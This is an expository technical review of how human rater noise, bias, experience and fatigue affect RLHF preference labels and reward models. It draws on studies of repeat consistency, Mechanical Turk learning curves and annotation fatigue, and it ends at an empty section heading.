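# Timing of human feedback collection and temporary rater noise in preference data

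## Preference labels, reward models and temporary rater error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, a crowd worker or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score answers roughly as the raters would. Developers then use its scores to train the language model. They now also use training signals that need no human opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests, but human judgement remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on whether raters' choices measure preferences at all.

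Collecting preference judgements takes weeks or months, during which the news changes, the labelling page changes, and new people join the work. Labels from a week affected by such changes might be less reliable than the rest or biased in one direction, and a model trained on them would learn the error. Hardly anyone has tested this directly on preference labels. Most of the evidence comes from related kinds of judgement, such as crowd work, film ratings and online surveys, where researchers measured accuracy, agreement or the level of ratings.

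### From a comparison to a reward

Meta collected preference labels for its Llama 2 chat models in a typical way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the rater wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, each from a different variant of the model, following written criteria for either helpfulness or safety. Raters had to choose one answer, and they also graded it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

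*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists what a researcher can usually see in the data: the prompt, the answers, the choice, often a timestamp, and less reliably an identifier for the rater. The rater's workload, breaks and recent reading are usually missing.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

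P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of zero gives a preference probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. Conversely, a preference probability of p implies a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Nobody observes the rewards directly, so training adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the labels. If the reward model already places the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the label adds 0.05 to the loss and hardly changes the model. If someone recorded the same label the wrong way round, it adds 3.05, and its pull on the model is about twenty times as strong. A single mistake on an obvious pair therefore does more damage than one on a close pair.

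The formula uses only the gap, so a rater who became harsher towards every answer by the same amount would give lower star ratings that week but the same preference labels. This limits what we can infer about preference data from a jump in ratings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same labels without a separate reward model, so errors in the labels affect the language model directly. It replaces the reward with the scaled logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model.

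### Noise and bias

Errors in preference labels can be noise or bias. Noise has no consistent direction and makes the labels less informative. Bias favours one kind of answer, so the reward model learns to favour it too.

The simplest model of noise uses a flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the opposite of the one the rater would give under normal conditions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the observed preference as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the true preference and ε the flip rate. Suppose 80% of raters would truly prefer answer A and 20% of labels flip. The observed preference is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The inferred reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still comes out ahead. The preferred answer stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%, because flipping multiplies the preference's distance from an even split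 by 1 − 2ε, which is still positive.

Flipped labels reduce precision. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for their noise-corrected version of DPO that grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Under that bound, offsetting a 20% flip rate takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

Suppose instead that raters have a bias, and for one week they favour longer answers by a fixed amount on the reward scale. The bias adds to the reward gap between the two answers when the better one is longer and subtracts from it when the better one is shorter. With a bias of 0.63, chosen to reproduce the 68% above, raters prefer the better answer at the following rates.

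| True preference for the better answer | Flip rate of 20% | Bias of 0.63 against the better answer | Bias of 0.63 towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 74% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 77% | 91% | 97% |

In the middle row, noise and an adverse bias give the same number, so no quantity of labels on that pair alone could distinguish them. In the top row, the adverse bias reverses the preference, as it does for every pair whose true gap is smaller than the bias. In the bottom row, where the pair is clear-cut, noise lowers the number by 18 points and the bias lowers it by only 4. This matters for quality control because gold items, the questions with known answers that managers mix into the work, tend to be clear-cut too, so they detect inattention well but often miss bias.

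Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random rater error but does not remove bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this in Bradley-Terry terms by letting the reward depend on the rater's state, such as mood or attention. If states vary independently from rater to rater and centre on a stable preference, their effect averages out as the data grow, but a lasting shift in the typical state biases the result however many labels are collected. Shared conditions also make raters less independent, so a hundred raters who have all read the same headline supply fewer than a hundred independent opinions. These raters may still agree with one another, in which case an agreement check would not reveal the problem. All of this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such a shift in any preference dataset.

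Real errors also don't occur at a single, uniform rate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) name fatigue and inattention among the causes and let the error probability vary by item, with more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts. Loss functions that correct for noise also have to account for this variation. For example, the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treat random flips separately from flips that depend on features of the answers. If noise rises in only one subject, such as medical questions during an epidemic, the reward gaps shrink only in that subject, and the language model is trained less strongly on it than it should be.

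Nobody has a firm figure for how much noise there is in an ordinary week. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, over several public datasets. It flagged 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer and 38.97% in HH-RLHF, both labelled by humans. These percentages are not measured flip rates, and the wide range probably reflects the method and the kind of data as much as the raters.

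In *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each pair. When scored against one randomly chosen annotator, reward models trained on these labels reached 59 to 60% accuracy, barely different from the untrained baseline's 59%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained models scored about 71% and the baseline 67%. Training had improved the models, but noise in the single labels had hidden the improvement. A week of noisy labels may therefore do more harm in the test set than in the training set.

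### Episodes and drift

An episode is a limited period in which labels differ from those before and after it. For example, raters might mark down every cheerful answer in the week after a disaster and then stop. Drift is a gradual, lasting change in how raters judge, such as when they slowly tire of phrases that a chatbot uses often.

What one can do about a change in the labels depends on whether it is a temporary episode or drift. An episode can be compared with the labels from before and after it. With drift, no period is obviously the normal one, and if the raters' taste has really changed, the newest labels are the ones to keep. Telling the two apart requires data from after the disturbance, so a dataset that ends during it is not enough.

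A harder problem is that "the preference the rater would give under normal conditions" assumes such a preference exists. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research and psychology to argue that people often form a judgement on the spot from whatever is salient. They accept that the usual assumption holds reasonably well where one answer is plainly better, but doubt it for contested matters such as harmfulness or political neutrality. If they are right, an event in the news supplies some of the material for a new preference more than it distorts a stored one. The flip rate then compares preferences formed in two sets of circumstances, and someone has to decide which set the model should learn from. The natural baseline for that comparison is how often the same rater repeats a preference in calm conditions.

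### Why the date of a label is tangled up with the model

Early projects tried to collect labels continuously while the model was training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, reports that it was hard to keep data quality high over a long period, and that drops in quality were often noticed only after a training run had ended. The alternative was to work in batches. Developers collect labels on the current model's answers, train a reward model, improve the language model, and then collect labels on the improved model's answers. This slower pace leaves time to check the labels.

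Meta followed this pattern for Llama 2, collecting labels in 14 weekly batches. It gathered fresh labels on the latest models before each new round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it trained on. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. Over that period, Meta added annotators, and the existing ones became more familiar with the task. Meta asked them to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones. It also asked for more dialogues with several turns, and the average example grew from 547 tokens (word fragments) to 1,008.

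Over the same weeks, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" grades rose sharply. Meta attributes this to improved models, which meant raters were more often choosing between two good answers. That is plausible, but raters losing confidence or care could also produce such a rise. Model version, prompt difficulty and staff experience all changed over the same period, so the batches alone cannot show what caused it, a problem statisticians call confounding.

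As models improve, the true gaps between answers also shrink, so a bias of the same size reverses more verdicts. The same disturbance would therefore do more harm in week 14 than in week 1. The last batch made up more than a sixth of all of Meta's comparisons and was the main source of labels on the newest model's answers, so discarding it after a bad final week would have been a large loss.

Recent practice looks much the same. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, following instructions agreed with the customer, with the early batches more likely to be discarded. This would be consistent with raters still learning the task, but unclear instructions would have the same effect. For preference data on vision tasks, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pool of competing models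 that Meta updated every week.

The chat-character project went through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues changed the annotators' questions to reflect new features and newly noticed failures, but they kept two core questions throughout and tried to keep the guidelines steady. After version 12 used too many emoji, they adjusted the guidelines and changed the mix of training data at the same time. If later labels favor emoji less, the cause could be the new guidelines, the new data or the new models.

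Nie and colleagues also tested reward models on batches that were not in their training data. A reward model trained on labels up to 23 September 2024 matched the annotator's choice in 72.5% of pairs from the September batch, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the batch dated 18 October. When annotators chatted with the character live instead of reading a finished conversation, accuracy on the October batch was 50.3%, about chance. Adding the October labels to the training data raised accuracy on October's finished conversations to 72.1%.

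A monitoring system that tracked only this accuracy would have raised an alarm every month. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results on live chats to changed conversations or a harder task. They see no conflict between the batches, since reward models trained on later labels did about as well on the September batch as before. This is evidence against a wholesale reversal in what annotators wanted, but a smaller shift is still possible because a reward model could learn to recognise each version's style and apply a different standard to it.

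The solution is a frozen reference, which is a fixed set of answer pairs that raters judge again in every batch. If verdicts on these pairs change, the model version cannot be the cause. Few datasets allow this check. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the more widely used ones lack the repeated items or the time data it needs.

### Three suspected triggers

The first possible cause of temporary rater error is a salient event, such as an election, a disaster or a chatbot scandal. Such an event draws many raters' attention to one subject at the same time, and if people judge by what is salient, their judgments on that subject could shift in the same direction. Good evidence would be a change that begins on the date of the event, occurs among raters who were already working, affects pairs related to the subject but not unrelated pairs, and later fades. The prompts also have to stay fixed,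 because when raters write their own, as they did for Llama 2, an event can change what they ask about without changing how they judge.

An interface change, such as a new tie button, a different rating scale or a new layout for the answers, should cause a sharper shift in the labels, starting the hour the new page goes live and appearing across all subjects and among both old and new raters. Developers can also test for the effect directly by showing the old page to a random half of the raters for a week. Any difference beyond chance between the halves then comes from the page. Lambert describes a variety of interfaces and preference scales in use and notes how little research there is on how changing them affects the labels. A new scale may alter verdicts for as long as it stays in place, so only the part of the effect that fades as raters get used to the scale counts as an episode.

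Comparing how cohorts, groups of raters who started in the same period, judge the same pairs in the same week shows whether new raters judge differently. If the veterans' judgments hold steady and the newcomers' differ, neither the news nor the rating page explains the difference. Finding out whether it is temporary requires following individual raters, because a cohort's average can improve when its worst members leave, even if nobody has learned anything. If the newcomers who stay never converge with the veterans, the workforce has changed and waiting will not remove the difference.

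The triggers often occur together. A big model launch makes headlines, may come with a redesigned page, and draws in people who have never compared two answers before. An analyst can date the resulting shift from timestamps alone, but to identify its cause, the analyst also needs to know which rater gave each label and which version of the page the rater saw.

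## How often the same rater repeats a preference

People change their minds about which of two answers is better even when little has happened between the two judgements. An analyst who sees raters judging differently after an election therefore needs to know how much their judgements would have varied anyway. Analysts can measure this by showing raters the same pair again in an ordinary week and counting how often they repeat their choice. Few projects do this for preference labels, and one of the most direct figures comes from only ten people.

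### The same pairs, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. The 87 participants, recruited through the research site Prolific, supplied their own ChatGPT queries and a profile of personal memories. For each query, a model wrote one answer with access to the memories and one without. The participant then compared the two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

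Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

Some of the other 32% may not be reversals, because a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent. Participants chose "about the same" in 18% of the study's judgements. Someone who guessed at random but chose it that often would pick the original side about 41% of the time, so the ten raters were a little under halfway between guessing and perfect consistency.

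The uncertainty is large because there were so few raters. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 78%. They aren't quite independent, because each rater supplied seven or eight of them and some people are probably more consistent than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same rater would widen the interval to roughly 54% to 82%. The people who chose to return may also have been more conscientious than those who didn't. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, although larger studies of other choices found a difference in the same direction.

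Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the study tested its reward models only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better". This makes the test cleaner but excludes the close pairs, which a bias reverses most easily. A test set built this way would therefore be poorly suited to detecting the effects of a news event.

The best reward model predicted 72.8% of these choices, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes that as approaching the 73.9% at which raters repeated themselves. The model could still have a good deal of room to improve. A repeat compares two noisy answers with each other, while a prediction is compared with only one. Suppose that raters must pick a side, and that each answer independently departs from the rater's usual preference with probability ε. Two answers then match if both are usual or both are departures:

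P(same choice twice) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

A repeat rate of 73.9% corresponds to an ε of about 15%, so a model that always predicted each rater's usual preference would match about 85% of the labels. For the overall repeat rate of 68%, ε is 20%, which is a rough estimate of the flip rate in an ordinary week for pairs like these. The actual rate would be lower if many of the changed answers were moves to "about the same", and higher if raters repeated their first choices from memory.

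### Longer gaps and other kinds of judgement

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar level of inconsistency in tasks that involved no AI answers. Crowd workers judged whether text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred to something, with 50 items per task. Thirty people began, and 16 of them labelled everything again two weeks later. Those 16 gave the same label 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for word reference.

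These are category labels, so the figure does not carry over directly to preferences. Abercrombie and colleagues also picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the inconsistency is probably higher than it would be on a typical batch. All 16 annotators were inconsistent, repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers don't explain the result.

A repeat rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much time passed between the two judgments. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the gap grew, from a week to a month in one and from minutes to days in the other. A repeat in the same session partly measures memory. Over months, the rate can also reflect drift, as when a voter on a public comparison site slowly becomes harsher.

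Two studies of moral choices come closer to the format of a preference label, because participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 people saw the same few pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on controversial pairs.

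Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their most common answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the two patients' advantages were closely balanced. By the formula above, that corresponds to answers changing between two sessions about 11 to 32% of the time. Even these figures somewhat understate the inconsistency, because each person's most common answer is calculated from the same responses. Someone who answered at random six times would match their most common answer 66% of the time on average.

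Choosing between patients differs from choosing between chatbot answers, but the effect of difficulty should carry over, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. So there is no single normal repeat rate. A batch with more close pairs will produce more changed answers even if the raters haven't changed, so the rate may fall just because the chatbots have improved and their answers are harder to tell apart.

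### What a changed answer can mean

The discussion so far assumes that every rater has a usual preference and that some answers stray from it. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption. They describe a genuine preference as one that holds up over time and across different wordings of the same question, though it may not be fully settled. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, so a different wording or mood can change it. A measurement artefact comes from the process of collecting the label, for instance when a rater misreads the scale or skips the text. They add a fourth category, the non-attitude, for a rater who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it.

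Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which they count as a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that merely repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 from the same rater, who probably hadn't read it carefully when giving it 47, since the answer was an obvious failure. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

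These counts depend on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person could have an opinion about. They also cover only inconsistent cases, so they give no rate of inconsistency. The wider comparison of similar prompts gives no firm rate either, because the share of pairs with a gap of 15 points or more was about 20% in the main analysis but 55% in a check on a larger pool. The verdicts are also absolute, so they can shift without any change in which answer a rater prefers.

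The second dataset, PluriHarms, shows more clearly how a constructed preference can create either noise or bias. Its raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they judged equivalent but differently worded. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving almost identical averages of 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters differed by that much, and the averages were 80 and 65 because the wording had moved many raters in the same direction. Neither dataset tests whether a news event also shifts many raters' preference labels in the same direction.

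A changed answer can also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people identify techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling job. It points out that perfect agreement with their earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions, while others varied with no clear pattern. Developers would want to keep the shift to fewer features if it reflects more thought, but a pair of answers alone can't show whether it does.

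### Removing inconsistent raters

One response is to drop raters who seem inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so they measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

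The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect on majority labels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and checking whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Their headline figure is that filtering changes 18.6% of majority labels, but this may combine the two results, since 17 and 11 together make up 18.6% of about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed about 11%.

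Filtering changed how harm was rated in the dataset, but it is unclear whether the change was an improvement. The ratio compares different prompts, which may deserve different scores. A rater who considers every question about self-injury dangerous will look consistent, while one who distinguishes requests for methods from requests for safety advice may look inconsistent despite arguably doing the job better. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

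This is one form of a common objection to filtering, that it also removes people with unusual but real views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may discard valid labels along with the noise, and leave open whether it improves the resulting reward model. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues note that poor work on subjective tasks is hard to tell apart from a sincere difference of opinion. They propose judging raters by how consistent their own labels are, which is fairer to dissenters than judging them by agreement with the majority. Someone who always prefers blunt answers would pass even if few others shared that preference.

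A self-consistency check penalises raters who are torn or who have learned something, and it passes anyone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues instead use a second round of annotation to separate valid differences from mistakes. For preference labels, asking a rater about a surprising choice before discarding it seems a sensible precaution, at least where such choices are few.

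### Disagreement between raters is a different quantity

Most projects have several raters each judge an item once, because it is cheaper than bringing people back. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Disagreement between raters is not a reliable substitute for this measure, because the two can differ widely. The table gives three invented cases for a single pair of answers.

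| Case | Two raters agree in the same week | One rater repeats a choice across the two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone usually prefers A, and 20% of labels flip | 68% | 68% |
| 80% of raters always choose A and 20% always choose B | 68% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A before an event and B after it | 100% | 0% |

In the first two cases, raters agree with one another equally often, although one case has noisy raters and the other has steady raters with different tastes. In the third, raters share a strong reaction to the news, which a check on agreement within each week would miss.

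Agreement within raters and agreement between raters also differ in real data, though less neatly. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with themselves 74.2%. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, agreement averaged 0.44 within a rater and about 0.32 between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported the reverse order. Two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated better with each other's (0.68) than with their own earlier ones. This shouldn't be read as the usual pattern, because the annotators had first disagreed sharply on many of these texts, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second measurement.

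Studies also treat ties differently, which makes their results harder to compare. According to *MindTailor* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that people comparing chatbot answers agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. The 68% from the memory study matches neither method, because its first choices were never ties but its second choices could be.

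Abercrombie and colleagues suggest finding out why raters disagree by measuring both how often they agree with each other and how often they repeat their own earlier answers. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict their own answers, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. They expected few cases of raters who agree with each other but not with their past selves, and gave shifts in values after movements such as #MeToo as a possible exception. Their own test did not support this scheme. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates, and the researchers often disagreed about the sorting. Both measures are useful, but they don't identify the cause of disagreement by themselves.

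### How ordinary inconsistency hides an episode

If raters change a third of their answers in a normal week, a changed answer after an event is weak evidence that the event had an effect. Suppose raters choose against their usual preference 20% of the time in calm weeks and 30% of the time during an episode. Two choices from calm weeks would then match 68% of the time, while a choice from a calm week and one from the episode would match 62% of the time. An analyst would need roughly 1,000 repeats from calm weeks and another 1,000 that span the start of the episode to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the calm-week flip rate were 5%, the same ten-point rise would lower the repeat rate from about 91% to 82%, and about 230 repeats of each kind would be enough.

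A sample the size of the memory study's would often miss even a complete loss of consistency. If raters had to pick a side and chose entirely at random one week, their repeat rate would fall from 68% to 50%. A comparison of 75 repeats with another 75 would miss this drop more than a third of the time, and more often after accounting for the small number of raters.

Noise also makes bias harder to see, because it shrinks every shift by the factor 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, an event that turns a tenth of raters towards the more cautious answer would move the recorded share by only six points. The direction of the changes can help reveal bias, since ordinary inconsistency has no preferred direction. If 32 of 100 repeated choices change, about 16 should move towards the more cautious answer and 16 away from it. A split of 24 to 8 would be hard to explain as ordinary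 noise, even though the repeat rate is the same as in a normal week.

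## Rater experience curves on Mechanical Turk

The estimates of ordinary inconsistency above give each rater a single flip rate for all calm weeks, but that rate may depend on experience. Someone in their first hour of comparing chatbot answers could well choose less consistently than someone who has done it for a month. If so, hiring new raters would make a week's labels noisier, even with no event in the news and no change to the rating page.

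As raters gain experience, they can learn the task and make fewer mistakes, work faster, and tire or lose interest within a session. Weak raters can leave, which also raises average quality. A chart of average quality over time combines all four effects.

### Nine million annotations

The best evidence that experience matters little comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, examined records from three jobs about images. Workers described parts of a picture in short phrases in one job, and wrote and answered questions about a picture in another. In the verification job, they voted on whether someone else's question was relevant and its answer correct. The jobs ran for three to nine months, and the accuracy figures cover workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

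| Job | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Their share of all annotations | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 of 2,674 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Verification | 177 of 3,913 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

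The averages moved by about one point, while individual workers moved by about three, some up and some down, partly by chance. These changes don't look like fatigue accumulating over months.

Accuracy in this study means agreement with other workers. A description or an answer counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and a verification vote counted as correct if it matched the majority of three. This measure would miss a shift that all the workers shared. Hata and colleagues partly addressed this by sending 15,000 items to three new workers six months later. The new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. This check is close to a frozen reference and is good evidence that the pool's standard for a correct statement about a picture did not drift. However, these were factual items, and a majority of three hides many individual errors, so the result is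 not a reason to expect single preference labels to be as stable.

### Who and what the curves cover

The 100-task cut-off removes most workers. In the verification job, 3,736 of the 3,913 workers fell below it. They completed about five tasks each and together cast a third of the votes. These short-stay workers most resemble a wave of new raters.

Early learning is hard to see on the time axis, even for workers who stayed. Hata and colleagues rescaled each worker's record to a percentage of their whole stay. The median long-term verifier completed 181 tasks of 50 votes each, so 1% of the stay is about 90 votes. A worker could spend the first 50 votes working out what "relevant" means without visibly changing the curve. Hata and colleagues mention that many workers had a very brief learning curve over their first few tasks and were steady afterwards.

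The work was also easy to check. In a later experiment, one attention check paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress, a mismatch that anyone looking at the picture would reject. As with clear-cut gold items, steady accuracy here shows only that raters kept paying attention.

The same data contain some evidence that workers changed their approach while their accuracy stayed the same. Over a worker's time on the task, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers relied on stock phrases that fit almost any picture, and such phrases can still be true. A preference rater could form a similar habit, such as picking the longer answer whenever the choice takes effort, and gold items and repeat items would probably not reveal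 it.

### Learning in the first few dozen labels

Räbiger (2018), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, looked closely at workers' early labels, the part that the rescaled curves compress. Forty-four students at two universities labelled tweets about a US presidential election as relevant or irrelevant, factual or not, and positive or negative. Most of them labelled either 50 or 150 tweets. The time they took per tweet fell quickly, then levelled off after about 20 tweets in the 50-tweet group and about 40 in the 150-tweet group. Räbiger calls the period before this levelling off the learning phase.

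Räbiger compared the labels from the two periods by training a simple program for each student. The program predicted a tweet's label from that student's labels on the most similar tweets. Programs trained on a student's last 20 or 40 labels predicted more accurately than programs trained on the first 20 or 40, at both universities and at every setting. "Reliable" in this study therefore means predictable from the student's other labels, and nobody checked whether the labels were correct.

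The comparison also favours the late labels. For a student with 50 tweets, the program trained on tweets 1 to 20 was tested on tweets 21 to 50, while the program trained on tweets 31 to 50 was tested only on tweets 21 to 30. The student labelled those ten tweets just before the ones used to train the late program. If a student's standard drifts during a session, that closeness alone would make the late program more accurate.

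It is also odd that the learning phase was twice as long for students with more tweets to label, since the task was the same. Räbiger suspects the progress bar, which moved faster for students with the short list and may have kept them attentive. The boundary between the phases comes from labeling speed, so a gain in skill is hard to separate from a change of pace. The result suggests to me that the first few dozen labels differ from later ones, but I wouldn't use it to decide how many to discard.

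Four students labelled 500 tweets over three sessions. After a break of up to a day they resumed at their old pace, but after three or four days they started slowly again. Four people are too few to be sure, but returning raters may behave like new ones for a while.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 annotators marked techniques of social influence in dialogues. They labelled 30 texts, then about 174 more, and then the same 30 again. By the final round they were faster, at 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and more certain of their answers, but agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. A language model shown the 30 texts as examples matched the annotators' labels on other texts slightly better when the examples had the later labels, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521.

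The annotators had a calibration session after the first round, so instruction may explain this gain as well as practice does. The test labels also came from after that session. Some changes had a clear direction. The technique "labeling" became 46% more common in the second round, and "liking" became 25% less common. Learning can therefore remove both noise and a bias that newcomers share.

### Speed and fatigue

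Workers in the verification job went from 4.5 seconds per vote to under 3.4, about 25% faster, with no loss of accuracy. Practice normally makes workers faster, so a speedup alone is a poor warning sign.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which quality did seem to fall. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement dropped from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Speed did not explain the drop, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off.

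The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the growing gaps to university deadlines and tests, which coincided with the drop in batch five. That would make the drop something like an episode, with outside pressure affecting all the raters at once. But the students may well have also been sitting together and talking early on, since all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, even though the labelling tool hid their answers from one another. In that case, the early agreement was too high, and part of the decline was a return to independent work.

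Fatigue within a single session is easier to see when the items have known answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second hundred pictures for only 18 workers (0.7%). Chance could account for some of these drops, because a worker with a steady accuracy of 85% would show one that large about one time in fifty.

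The individual curves are more worrying than the total. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, and then their accuracy collapsed. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120, recovered fully, and still passed nine of the ten attention checks. Nine of the 18 workers passed the checks overall. A few checks per session can easily miss a short lapse, which would be even harder to notice in a preference dataset with no answer key.

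Sorting 200 pictures is quick and easy, so results from that task may understate fatigue in harder judgements. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Comparing two long chatbot answers is probably harder than sorting pictures but easier than reading mammograms.

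Tired raters may also shift in a consistent direction. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people judge whether tweets were hateful or offensive, in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labeled "hateful" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive". The tweets were in random order, so differences between them should not explain the decline. Raters might have grown bored, or relaxed their standards after seeing many unpleasant tweets, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Raters judged each tweet on its own, so the decline would carry over to preference labels only if leniency helped one answer more than the other, for example if a tired rater stopped noticing a harmful detail in the longer answer.

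### Good days and bad days

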